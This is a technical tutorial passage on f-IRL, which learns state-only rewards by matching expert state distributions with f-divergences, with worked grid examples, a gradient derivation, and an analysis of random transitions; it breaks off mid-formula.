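# Learning state-only rewards by matching state distributions with f-divergences

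## Rewards, soft-optimal agents and state distributions

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that starts with records of an expert's behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. A reward is a numerical score for what an agent does. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible.

Some methods learn a reward that depends only on the agent's state, by matching how often the expert visits each state. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this matching to the f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. It gives an exact formula for how any of these measures changes as the reward changes, and a learning algorithm based on that formula.

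The motive for this work is that rewards are often hard to write down. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of early self-driving systems. Their designers wanted them to drive like a person and had no formula for that, but they could record people driving.

### A grid with a goal

A robot moves on a two-by-two grid. It starts in the bottom-left cell, S. Cell A is above S, cell B is to the right of S, and the goal, G, is the top-right cell. The robot has two actions, up and right. If an action would take it into a wall, it stays where it is. The run ends after four actions.

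The cells are the states and the buttons are the actions. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Each press on this board has only one possible outcome, but on a slippery board "up" might fail one time in ten. A trajectory is the record of one run, such as S, A, G, G, G. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and when runs have a fixed length, it may also depend on how many presses remain. The probability of a whole trajectory together with its actions is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the policy's and the dynamics' probabilities at every step.

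Suppose the robot earns 1 for every press that leaves it on G and 0 for every other press. Then the run S, A, G, G, G earns 3, and a robot that goes up and keeps pushing against the top wall (S, A, A, A, A) earns 0. This reward is state-only, written r(s). The usual definition is more general. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines the reward as a function of the state, the action and the next state.

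### Copying the policy or inferring the reward

The simplest way to learn from an expert is to copy its actions. Behaviour cloning does this by using supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action in each recorded state. It needs no reward, but small errors accumulate. A slightly wrong action takes the learner to a state the expert seldom visited, where there is little data to learn from and another error is more likely.

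Inverse reinforcement learning first fits a reward and then trains a policy on it. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, compare this with behavioural cloning on the task of driving quickly across a city. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, but it has no guidance at junctions the expert never passed. A learner that has learned a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

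The same thing happens on the board if an expert always goes up to A and then right to G, and we then put a wall between S and A. A learner that copied the expert's actions pushes "up" against the wall for the whole run, while one that inferred that G is worth reaching goes round by B. This works only if the inferred reward is actually on G, and demonstrations alone are not enough to establish that, because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

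### Why only the states

Most imitation methods expect demonstrations in the form of state-action pairs. There are good reasons to do without the actions.

Actions can be hard to record. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a person teaching a robot by moving its arm by hand. The robot can log its joint angles (states) and joint torques (actions), but this requires physical access to the robot and is sometimes impossible. A video of someone doing the same job is much easier to get, but it contains no torques.

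The other reason is that the expert's actions may be wrong for the learner. A slow robot cannot usefully copy a fast robot's motor commands. Even two robots of the same make can come to behave differently, and Burnwal and colleagues list mechanical faults, a draining battery, a change in surface friction and a heavier load as causes. If the two robots still share a set of states, the learner can try to visit the same states as the expert and find its own actions for reaching them.

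A person can also specify states without giving any demonstration. Ni and colleagues point out that in a safety-critical task, it may be easier to say that the expert never enters certain states than to tune a penalty until the learner avoids them.

A rival approach is to guess the missing actions. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), the robot first moves about on its own and records what it does. It uses those records to fit an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that led from one state to the next. The model then labels the expert's states with actions, and cloning proceeds as before. These labels have the advantage of being actions the learner itself would use, but any error in the model carries over into the policy.

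Neither approach solves the problem of an agent whose body cannot do what the expert did. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) addresses demonstrations in which some transitions are infeasible for the robot by estimating feasibility and giving those transitions less weight. Matching how often the expert visits each state is less strict than reproducing every transition, but it can also be infeasible.

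### The soft-optimal policy

Methods that learn rewards from demonstrations usually assume that the expert follows a soft-optimal policy. This policy maximises expected reward plus α times its own entropy, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the available actions, and α > 0 is the temperature. If the model instead assumed that the expert always took the best action, a single mistake would contradict it. As Gleave and Toyer explain, the entropy term lets the model treat an expert's mistakes as random, so that every set of demonstrations has some probability.

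The solution has a compact form. Let Q(s, a) be the soft value of taking action a in state s, meaning the reward the agent can expect from then on, together with the entropy bonus for later choices. Then

π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α ), where V(s) = α log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a) / α ).

V(s) is the soft value of the state, and it makes the probabilities in the first formula sum to one. Gleave and Toyer write these equations with α = 1. One computes Q and V by working backwards from the last press, where Q is just the immediate reward.

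Put the robot in A with one press left. "Right" takes it to G and earns 1, while "up" leaves it in A and earns 0. The probability of "right" is then 1 / (1 + exp(−1/α)):

| Temperature α | Probability of "right" | Probability of "up" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

When the temperature α is high, the robot chooses almost at random. As α falls towards zero, its policy approaches the ordinary optimal policy, which always presses "right". With two presses left and α = 1, the probability of "right" rises to 0.80, because reaching the goal now gives the reward twice.

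The policy depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature, so doubling every reward and the temperature α leaves it unchanged. The scale of a learned reward therefore means little without the temperature used with it. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) fixes the temperature at one and varies the size of the reward instead, recovering ordinary reinforcement learning as the rewards grow without limit.

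### Counting where the agent goes

Take two runs by an expert who heads straight for the goal, once by each route:

- S, A, G, G, G
- S, B, G, G, G

The visit count η(s) is the number of times a run passes through cell s. Ni and colleagues leave out the starting state because no policy can influence where a run begins, so each run contributes four steps. The first run has η(A) = 1 and η(G) = 3, and the second has η(B) = 1 and η(G) = 3. Across both runs, the expert spends one of its eight steps in A, one in B and six in G.

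The state marginal, ρ(s), is the share of time steps spent in each state, averaged over trajectories. It equals the expected value of η(s) divided by T, the number of steps in a run. For this expert, it is 1/8 for A, 1/8 for B and 3/4 for G. Burnwal and colleagues use a discounted version, which includes the starting state and gives earlier steps more weight, so numbers from different papers are not always directly comparable.

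A state marginal does not record the order of events or which steps belonged to the same run. For example, a robot that always waits in A for two steps has the same marginal as one that waits for one step in half its runs and three steps in the other half. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) point out in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* that two different policies can have the same state marginal, so matching marginals is not, strictly speaking, imitation.

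### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Suppose a learner has two runs of its own. In one, it goes up to A and stays against the top wall (S, A, A, A, A). In the other, it goes through B to G and stays there (S, B, G, G, G). Here is its state marginal next to the expert's:

| Cell | Expert, ρ_E(s) | Learner, ρ_θ(s) | Density ratio, u(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
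| G | 3/4 | 3/8 | 2 |

The density ratio u(s) is the expert's share divided by the learner's. It exceeds 1 where the learner goes too seldom and falls below 1 where it goes too often. An f-divergence puts each ratio through a function f and averages the results, weighting each state by the learner's share:

D_f(expert || learner) = Σₛ ρ_θ(s) f( u(s) ).

The function f must be convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards or runs straight, and must satisfy f(1) = 0. If the learner visits every state that the expert visits, the average of u(s) under the learner's distribution is 1. Because f is convex, the average of f(u(s)) is then at least f(1) = 0, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero when the two distributions agree. With continuous states, an integral replaces the sum.

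Three choices of f matter most for what follows. All logarithms are natural.

**Forward KL** (Kullback–Leibler) divergence uses f(u) = u log u. The formula becomes Σ ρ_E log(ρ_E / ρ_θ), which averages the log ratio over the states the expert visits. In the example it is 1/8 · log(1/4) + 1/8 · log 1 + 3/4 · log 2, or about 0.35.

**Reverse KL** uses f(u) = −log u, which gives Σ ρ_θ log(ρ_θ / ρ_E), the average log ratio over the states the learner visits. Here it is 1/2 · log 4 + 1/8 · log 1 + 3/8 · log(1/2), or about 0.43. This is larger than forward KL because the learner spends half its time in a cell where the expert spends an eighth.

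**Jensen-Shannon** compares both distributions with their average, m, which here is 5/16 for A, 1/8 for B and 9/16 for G. The formula is ½ KL(expert || m) + ½ KL(learner || m). The two KL terms are about 0.101 and 0.083, so the divergence is about 0.09. Swapping expert and learner leaves it unchanged. Ni and colleagues use f(u) = u log u − (1 + u) log((1 + u)/2), which omits the factor of one half and gives 0.18 for the same pair. This doubling does not move the minimum.

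Forward KL is infinite if the expert visits any state that the learner never visits, and reverse KL is infinite if the learner visits any state that the expert never visits. Jensen-Shannon divergence is finite in both cases and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

### The matching problem

The pieces now fit together. Let r_θ(s) be a state-only reward with adjustable parameters θ. On a small board θ could be one number per cell; Ni and colleagues use the weights of a small neural network. Each setting of θ defines a reward, the reward defines a soft-optimal policy, and that policy, run under the given dynamics, has a state marginal ρ_θ(s). The problem is to choose θ so that

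L_f(θ) = D_f( ρ_E || ρ_θ )

is as small as possible.

In this formulation, the learner's policy has no free parameters of its own, so the only way to change which states the learner visits is to change the reward that determines the policy. Ni and colleagues chose this setup because they want a stationary reward, a fixed reward that would lead a new policy trained from scratch to reproduce the expert's behaviour.

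The problem can be solved by hand when the reward has a single parameter. Let the reward be θ on G and 0 elsewhere, with α = 1. There are sixteen possible sequences of four presses. Eight put the agent on the goal for three steps, four for two steps, two for one step, and two for none. Because each press has a deterministic outcome, the soft-optimal policy gives each sequence a probability proportional to exp(total reward / α), and the state marginal follows by counting.

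| θ | Share in A | Share in B | Share in G | Forward KL from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.531 | 0.1015 |
| 1 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.691 | 0.0084 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.744 | 0.0001 |

As θ grows, the learner's shares approach the expert's 1/8, 1/8 and 3/4, but no finite θ reaches them because a soft-optimal robot always has some chance of wasting a press. A slightly slower expert would be easier to match. If it spent 69.1% of its steps on G and divided the rest evenly between A and B, θ = 1 would match it almost exactly. Some targets can't be matched by any policy. For example, no robot can spend all four counted steps on G, since the first press always lands it in A or B.

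Trial and error is enough for one parameter, but a neural network has thousands, so we need the gradient. This is the direction in θ along which the divergence rises fastest, and a step in the opposite direction reduces the divergence.

The problem statement leaves two questions open. The first is what difference the choice of divergence makes. Forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon all reach zero at a perfect match, so the choice can matter only before that match is reached, or when a perfect match is impossible. The second is whether the learned reward still works when the dynamics change. The fit above used a board with no wall between S and A, and L_f(θ) involves only that board. A reward that makes the learner match the expert there might not lead it to the goal once the wall is added.

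## How the gradient of the divergence is derived

The divergence L_f(θ) has an exact gradient that can be written in one line. Ni and colleagues prove, as Theorem 4.1 of their paper, that if the learner is soft-optimal for its current reward, then

∇L_f(θ) = (1 / αT) · cov( Σₜ h_f(u(s_t)), Σₜ ∇r_θ(s_t) ), with h_f(u) = f(u) − u f′(u).

Both sums run over the T counted steps of one trajectory. The covariance is taken over the learner's trajectories and equals the average of the product of the two sums minus the product of their averages. It is positive when trajectories where one sum is above average tend to have the other above average too.

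The proof first derives how the state marginal changes with the reward, and then how the divergence changes with the state marginal.

### The probability of a trajectory

Suppose, as on the two-by-two board, that every action has one certain outcome and every run starts in the same place. The soft-optimal policy chooses action a with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α). If a leads from s_t to s_{t+1}, its soft value is the reward there plus the soft value of carrying on from there:

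Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_{t+1}) + V(s_{t+1}).

The log-probability of that action, multiplied by α, is therefore r(s_{t+1}) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). Add these terms up along a whole run. Each V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first and the last, and the last is zero because nothing can be earned after the final press. What remains is the total reward of the run minus V(s_0), which is the same number for every run. So

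ρ_θ(τ) = p(τ) exp( R(τ) / α ) / Z, where R(τ) = Σₜ r_θ(s_t).

Here τ is a trajectory, including its actions, and p(τ) is its probability under the dynamics alone. On the board, p(τ) is 1 for a sequence the presses can produce and 0 otherwise. Z is the sum of all the numerators, so the probabilities add up to one.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses the same cancellation in a more general setting. When transitions are random, an extra term remains at each step, equal to the difference between the value of the state the agent reached and the value expected before the transition. The simple exponential formula requires this term to be zero.

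### From trajectories to state marginals

The state marginal is the expected visit count divided by T. Writing the expectation out with the formula above gives

ρ_θ(s) = Σ_τ p(τ) exp(R(τ)/α) η(s) / ( T Σ_τ p(τ) exp(R(τ)/α) ).

The T in the denominator is there because the visit counts of any one trajectory add up to T.

The total reward of a trajectory is the sum over states of visit count times reward, so its derivative with respect to r(x), with the rewards at other states held fixed, is the visit count η(x). Differentiating exp(R(τ)/α) therefore multiplies it by η(x)/α. In the numerator, η(s) becomes η(s)η(x)/α, and the denominator gains a factor of η(x)/α inside its sum.

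The quotient rule then gives two terms. The first is the average of η(s)η(x) over the learner's trajectories, divided by αT. The second is the product of the separate averages of η(s) and η(x), also divided by αT. Their difference is a covariance:

∂ρ_θ(s) / ∂r(x) = (1 / αT) · cov( η(s), η(x) ).

A higher reward at x makes trajectories through x more likely. The share of s rises if those trajectories also visit s more often than usual, and falls if they visit it less often. When s and x are the same state, the covariance is a variance, so raising a state's own reward never lowers its share. A high temperature α weakens these effects, because a learner that chooses almost at random responds little to reward.

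### The chain rule through f

The divergence is Σₛ ρ_θ(s) f(u(s)), with u(s) = ρ_E(s)/ρ_θ(s). The learner's share of s enters twice, once as the weight in front and once in the denominator of u. Differentiating with respect to ρ_θ(s) by the product rule gives

f(u) + ρ_θ(s) · f′(u) · ( −ρ_E(s) / ρ_θ(s)² ) = f(u) − u f′(u) = h_f(u).

So h_f(u(s)) is the rate at which the divergence grows as the learner's share of s grows. Multiplying by the effect of r(x) on each share, and adding over the states, gives

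∂L_f / ∂r(x) = (1 / αT) Σₛ h_f(u(s)) cov( η(s), η(x) ).

Summing h_f(u(s)) over the states, weighted by visit counts, is the same as summing h_f(u(s_t)) over the steps of the trajectory, so the sum over s can move inside the covariance. If the rewards depend on shared parameters θ, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to θ as the sum over x of ∂L_f/∂r(x) times ∇r_θ(x). This turns η(x) into Σₜ ∇r_θ(s_t), which gives the theorem's formula at the start of this section.

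Each half of the proof has also been used separately. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the step from f to h_f to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in many small steps, and needs no reward parameters to do so. *f-Policy Gradients* (2023) uses the visit-count argument with the parameters in the policy. Its gradient multiplies the summed gradients of the actions' log-probabilities, Σₜ ∇log π(a_t | s_t), by a sum of derivatives of f. For a soft-optimal policy under deterministic dynamics, Σₜ ∇log π(a_t | s_t) equals Σₜ ∇r_θ(s_t) minus its average, all divided by α. Substituting that expression, and adjusting for the learner coming first in the paper's divergence, also gives the f-IRL formula.

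The same argument applies to any smooth loss that depends on the learner's state marginal, with the derivative of that loss replacing h_f in the covariance. Ni and colleagues use this to cover integral probability metrics, a family that includes the Wasserstein distance. These metrics compare two distributions using the function whose averages under them differ most, and the negative of that function replaces h_f. If f has a kink, as it does for total variation distance, they choose one of the possible slopes there.

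### The three divergences

The function h_f takes a line of calculus for each divergence.

For forward KL, f(u) = u log u and f′(u) = log u + 1. Subtracting u f′(u) from f(u) cancels the logarithms and leaves −u.

For reverse KL, f(u) = −log u and f′(u) = −1/u. Then u f′(u) = −1, and h_f(u) = 1 − log u.

For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, f(u) = u log u − (1 + u) log((1 + u)/2). Its derivative is f′(u) = log u − log((1 + u)/2), because the +1 and −1 from the product rule cancel. Therefore, f(u) − u f′(u) = −log((1 + u)/2) = log 2 − log(1 + u).

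| Divergence | f(u) | h_f(u) | h_f(u) without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | −u | −u |
| Reverse KL | −log u | 1 − log u | −log u |
| Jensen-Shannon (doubled) | u log u − (1 + u) log((1 + u)/2) | log 2 − log(1 + u) | −log(1 + u) |

Adding a constant c to h_f doesn't change the gradient. Because all trajectories have the same length, it adds the same amount, cT, to the first sum on each one, and a constant has zero covariance with any quantity. More fundamentally, the learner's shares always add up to one, so no change of reward can raise them all together. Ni and colleagues can therefore leave the log 2 out of their table. With reverse KL, the expert's shares enter h_f only through their logarithm, so multiplying them all by the same number just adds a constant to h_f and also leaves the gradient unchanged.

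The visit counts η(x) also add up to T on every trajectory. When each state has its own reward, the entries of the gradient therefore add up to zero, so gradient descent doesn't change the average reward across states.

The Jensen-Shannon row uses twice the standard divergence, so its gradient is also doubled, which matters when comparing step sizes across divergences. *Adaptive and Efficient Models for Intent Recognition* (Gupta, 2021), a thesis by one of the inventors of f-IRL, gives the undoubled formula beside the same f.

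All three versions of h_f fall as u rises. For any convex f, h_f never rises with u, because h_f′(u) = −u f″(u) and f″ is never negative. Ni and colleagues conclude that gradient descent raises the reward of trajectories with a high total density ratio. This is exact for forward KL, where the first sum is minus the total of u. Reverse KL uses the total of log u instead, which can rank trajectories differently. For example, a trajectory with ratios 1.9 and 0.1 has a higher total than one with 0.9 and 0.9 (2.0 against 1.8), but a much lower total of log u (−1.66 against −0.21).

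The gradient can be checked numerically on the one-parameter board from before. The reward is θ on G and 0 elsewhere, so Σₜ ∇r_θ(s_t) is the visit count η(G). At θ = 0 all sixteen sequences of presses are equally likely, and η(G) has variance 1.109. The density ratio is 0.533 in A and B and 1.412 on G. Each extra step on G therefore changes the total of −u by −0.878, and the covariance is −0.878 × 1.109, or −0.975. Dividing by αT = 4 gives a gradient of −0.244, so raising θ from 0 to 0.1 should lower forward KL by about 0.024. Computed directly, the divergence falls from 0.1015 to 0.0796, or by 0.022. The drop is slightly smaller than predicted because the curve flattens as θ grows.

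### One step and three states

A smaller example shows how the divergences differ. A robot presses one of three buttons once, ending in a state called left, middle or right. With α = 1 and every reward at 0, it reaches each state a third of the time. The expert reaches them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Because a trajectory contains a single counted step, η(s) is 1 for one state and 0 for the others. The gradient with respect to r(s) then simplifies to ρ_θ(s) times the amount by which h_f(u(s)) exceeds its average under the learner.

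| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's share | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Learner's share | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Density ratio u | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Gradient, forward KL | −0.267 | 0.033 | 0.233 |
| Gradient, reverse KL | −0.276 | −0.045 | 0.321 |
| Gradient, Jensen-Shannon (doubled) | −0.128 | 0.001 | 0.127 |

Since descent steps go against the gradient, all three divergences raise the reward on the left and lower it on the right. In the middle, forward KL lowers the reward, reverse KL raises it, and Jensen-Shannon barely changes it.

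The learner visits the middle state slightly too often, 1/3 of the time compared with 0.3 for the expert, so lowering that state's reward seems like the natural correction. Forward KL always makes this correction in a one-step problem, because the average of u under the learner is 1 and the reward rises where u is above 1 and falls where it is below.

Reverse KL compares −log u with its average, which is the reverse KL divergence itself, here 0.24. The state on the right raises this average because the learner visits it more than three times as often as the expert does. Any state with a ratio u above exp(−0.24), or about 0.79, has a below-average −log u and gets a higher reward. This includes the middle state, whose ratio of 0.9 is just below the Jensen-Shannon threshold of about 0.905.

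The disagreement changes the learner's behaviour. After one descent step of size 1, forward KL moves the three shares to 0.426, 0.316 and 0.258, while reverse KL moves them to 0.427, 0.339 and 0.235. Under reverse KL, the middle share moves away from its target of 0.3, and the right share falls further than under forward KL. The divergences differ only in the route the learner takes, since all three gradients are zero when the rewards equal the logarithms of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which reproduce the expert exactly.

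### Visit counts as a matrix

When each state has its own reward, the theorem takes a compact form:

∇L_f = (1 / αT) · C · h.

C is the covariance matrix of the visit counts, with one row and one column per state, and h is the list of values h_f(u(s)). The choice of divergence and the expert's behaviour affect h but not C, which depends on the learner and its environment.

Longer trajectories give C more structure. Suppose a robot makes two presses. The first takes it to state a or state b. From a it can stay in a or go to b, and from b it can only go to c. The three possible trajectories, aa, ab and bc, are equally likely when α = 1 and every reward is 0. The soft-optimal robot goes to a first two times out of three, because a leaves it a further choice and its objective rewards the entropy of that choice.

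The visit counts for a, b and c are (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) on the three trajectories. Their covariances are:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| b | −1/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| c | −1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |

The entry linking b and c is positive because the only way to reach c is through b, so a higher reward on c also raises b's share of visits. This cannot happen in a one-step problem, where each visit to one state takes the place of a visit to another.

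If the expert follows aa, ab and bc with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, its state marginal is 0.7 in a, 0.2 in b and 0.1 in c. The learner's is 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the expert-to-learner density ratios are 1.4, 0.6 and 0.6. Putting h = (−1.4, −0.6, −0.6) into the matrix formula gives a forward KL gradient of (−0.267, 0.133, 0.133).

The same numbers follow from the theorem in its original form. The density ratios along the three trajectories add up to 2.8, 2.0 and 1.2, and their average is 2.0. Forward KL therefore favours aa over bc. The sum for ab equals the average, so ab contributes nothing to the covariance.

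### The MaxEnt IRL gradient

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) is the older method closest to f-IRL. It picks the reward that makes the expert's trajectories most likely. This is the same as minimising KL(expert || learner) between distributions over whole trajectories, whereas f-IRL with forward KL compares distributions over single states.

The log-probability of a trajectory is R(τ)/α − log Z, plus a term that does not involve the reward. The derivative of R(τ)/α with respect to r(s) is η(s)/α, and the derivative of log Z is the learner's average of η(s)/α. Averaging over the expert's trajectories, and changing the sign because the aim is to minimise, gives the gradient

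(1/α) ( average η(s) of the learner − average η(s) of the expert ) = (T/α) ( ρ_θ(s) − ρ_E(s) ).

The factor T appears because the average visit count is T times the state marginal. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) proves the corresponding identity for any feature of states and actions. Ni and colleagues write the gradient with the opposite sign, as an ascent direction.

MaxEnt IRL thus lowers the reward where the learner goes too often and raises it where the learner goes too rarely. The two gradients are equal for one-step trajectories, because C then has the simple form that turns −u into ρ_θ − ρ_E. In the three-button example, the learner's shares minus the expert's are −0.267, 0.033 and 0.233, which match the forward KL row of the table.

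In the two-step example they differ:

| Gradient with respect to | r(a) | r(b) | r(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL between state marginals | −0.267 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| MaxEnt IRL | −0.400 | 0.267 | 0.133 |

The two rows are not multiples of each other, since their proportions are −2 : 1 : 1 and −3 : 2 : 1. Both agree with direct calculation, in which raising r(a) by 0.1 lowers the divergence between state marginals from 0.082 to 0.058 and the divergence between trajectory distributions from 0.148 to 0.112.

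The two losses also differ in convexity. With one reward per state, the MaxEnt IRL loss is convex because it is log Z minus a linear function of the rewards, so every local minimum is global. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a closely related loss remains convex even when the dynamics are random. Forward KL between state marginals also contains log Z, but it subtracts logarithms of sums of exponentials, which are convex too, and the difference of two convex functions need not be convex. Gradient descent is therefore not guaranteed to find the best reward, even with an exact gradient.

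### Does forward KL matching maximise likelihood?

In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) develop a method that raises the likelihood of the expert's behaviour at every update, and they argue that several earlier methods have the same goal, explicitly or implicitly. The two-step example contradicts their claim that, for f-IRL with a KL divergence and a state-only reward, the gradient is proportional to minus the gradient of the likelihood.

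To find where their proof goes wrong, write both gradients in the same terms. For each trajectory, let ū be the average of u(s_t) over its steps, and let ḡ be the average of ∇r_θ(s_t). Then:

- The forward KL gradient is −(T/α) times the covariance of ū and ḡ across trajectories.
- The MaxEnt IRL gradient is −(T/α) times the covariance of u and ∇r_θ across all steps of all trajectories, pooled together.

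By the law of total covariance, the pooled covariance equals the covariance between trajectory averages plus the average covariance within trajectories. MaxEnt IRL uses the full pooled covariance, while f-IRL uses only the covariance between trajectory averages.

In Appendix B, Chen and colleagues start from the covariance between trajectories but omit the minus sign that comes from h_f(u) = −u. They correctly rewrite the average of ū times ḡ as the average of u∇r_θ minus the average covariance within trajectories. They then replace this average covariance with the pooled covariance, which is valid only if the covariance between trajectories, the gradient they set out to calculate, is zero.

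With properly normalised state marginals, the rest of their argument would subtract the pooled covariance from itself, and the f-IRL gradient would be zero for every reward. They avoid this result because the two copies of the covariance are scaled differently. Their setting discounts later steps by a factor γ and uses a measure of state visits that sums to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1. Converting between the two scales multiplies only one copy of the covariance by 1 − γ, so the subtraction leaves −γ times the covariance, which they interpret as proportional to the likelihood gradient.

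In the two-step example, the missing part comes entirely from the trajectory ab. The density ratio is constant along the other two trajectories, at 1.4 on aa and 0.6 on bc, but it takes both values along ab. The within-trajectory covariance for ab is 0.2 with respect to r(a) and −0.2 with respect to r(b). Averaging over the three equally likely trajectories and multiplying by −T/α = −2 gives (−0.133, 0.133, 0), which is the difference between the two rows of the table.

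The two gradients are equal if the within-trajectory covariance averages to zero. This happens when u is constant along every trajectory, for example when each trajectory has one step or stays in one state.

Under another assumption, the two gradients are proportional but not equal. Suppose each state has its own action, which leads there in one step from any other state. The states at successive steps are then independent draws from the same distribution. The covariance between trajectory averages is the pooled covariance divided by T, and the f-IRL gradient is 1/T times the MaxEnt IRL gradient. This assumption is far from true of a walking robot, whose position at one moment largely determines its position at the next.

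When the expert can be matched exactly, the two methods can still reach the same reward. In the two-step example, a reward of log 3 on a and c and 0 on b makes the learner follow aa, ab and bc with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Every density ratio is then 1, so both gradients are zero.

If the reward is too simple to reproduce the expert, the methods can give different answers. For example, if the reward is θ on a and 0 on b and c, the likelihood is highest at θ = 0.64, while forward KL between state marginals is lowest at θ = 0.60. The two objectives therefore differ by more than a constant or a positive factor, since neither would change the best θ.

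The likelihood objective corresponds to a KL divergence between trajectory distributions, not state distributions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning, of which MaxEnt IRL is the standard case, is equivalent to maximum likelihood given unlimited expert data. With finitely many demonstrations, the equivalence still holds if the dynamics are deterministic. Ni and colleagues treat matching trajectories, state-action pairs and states as separate objectives.

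The error does not affect Chen and colleagues' method, because its updates use the likelihood objective directly. Their guarantee that the likelihood never falls assumes that the policy is optimised exactly at every stage, but it does not depend on the claim about f-IRL. For the same reason, the guarantee does not apply to f-IRL.

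## What random transitions do to the formula

The exponential formula for trajectories, p(τ) exp(R(τ)/α) / Z, comes from adding up soft values along a trajectory. Nearly all of these values cancel, but only if each action has one certain outcome. When transitions are random, the formula no longer gives the trajectories of the soft-optimal policy, but those of an agent that could choose the outcomes of its actions as well as the actions themselves.

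Ni and colleagues define the dynamics as probabilities, which allows random transitions, and do not say that their result requires deterministic ones. Their theorem is correct for the distribution the formula defines, but it holds for a soft-optimal learner only if the dynamics are deterministic and every run starts in the same state.

### A safe action and a gamble

Suppose an agent makes a single choice, with α = 1. The safe action leads to a state worth 0. The risky action leads to a state worth either +2 or −2, with equal chance.

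The formula gives the safe run a weight of exp(0) = 1, the lucky run ½ exp(2) ≈ 3.69 and the unlucky run ½ exp(−2) ≈ 0.07. Dividing by their sum, 4.76, turns the weights into probabilities. The soft-optimal policy instead averages over the lucky and unlucky outcomes before choosing an action. Both actions then have a soft value of 0, so the policy picks each half the time.

| | Formula | Soft-optimal policy |
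|---|---|---|
| Probability of the risky action | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the good outcome after it | 0.98 | 0.50 |

No policy could produce the 0.98, because a policy can't influence the coin. More generally, Gleave and Toyer point out that if a transition has probability ε, no policy can make a trajectory containing it more likely than ε. The formula exceeds that limit, giving the lucky run a probability of 0.78 when the most any policy could achieve is 0.5.

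The formula's probabilities also barely depend on how bad the bad outcome is. If that outcome were worth −100 instead of −2, the formula's probability for the risky action would fall only from 0.790 to 0.787, while the soft-optimal policy would almost never take that action.

Levine traces the problem to the soft value of an action. The formula implies

Q(s, a) = α log E[ exp( (r(s′) + V(s′)) / α ) ],

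where s′ is the random next state. The exponential lets the best outcome dominate, so the risky action comes out worth 1.33. The correct value is the plain average, E[r(s′) + V(s′)], which is 0. Levine describes the faulty version as an agent that controls the dynamics too, but pays a penalty for departing from the true ones. Here, making the coin land well for certain would cost log 2, or about 0.69, and would secure a reward of 2.

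Economists also use the plain average. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that their standard model of discrete choices leads to the same policy. In that model, a person always takes the best option, but each option's value includes a private random shock. The person still averages over the possible next states.

Other inverse reinforcement learning methods handle random transitions separately. When the dynamics are deterministic, *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assigns exponentially higher probability to control sequences with a lower cost. When the dynamics are random, it uses the expected cost instead, which would treat the safe and risky actions above as equally good.

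### Random starting states

The formula distorts a random start in the same way. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a robot starts in room X or room Y. From X the robot can go to A or B, and from Y it can only go to C. If every reward is 0, the formula gives the three possible runs equal weight, so it assigns a probability of 2/3 to starting in X, though the true probability is 1/2. X gets extra weight because its soft value includes the entropy of the choice between A and B.

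In general, the formula multiplies the probability of each starting state by a factor that grows with its soft value. Ni and colleagues leave the starting state out of the visit counts, but the factor still changes how often the later states appear. In this example, it lowers C's share from a half to a third.

### The gradient that does hold

The derivation below is original, as are the worked examples, although the result is a special case of a published one.

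In the true probability of a trajectory, P(τ), only the policy's factors depend on θ, and log π = (Q − V)/α, so

∇log P(τ) = (1/α) Σₜ ( ∇Q(s_t, a_t) − ∇V(s_t) ).

The derivative of an average over trajectories is the average of the same quantity multiplied by ∇log P(τ), provided the quantity itself does not depend on θ. Applying this to the visit count η(s), and dividing by T, gives the derivative of the state marginal. Because probabilities always add up to one, ∇log P(τ) has an average of zero, and the average product is therefore a covariance. The step from f to h_f does not involve the dynamics and stays as it was. The result is

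∇L_f(θ) = (1 / αT) · cov( Σₜ h_f(u(s_t)), Σₜ ( ∇Q(s_t, a_t) − ∇V(s_t) ) ),

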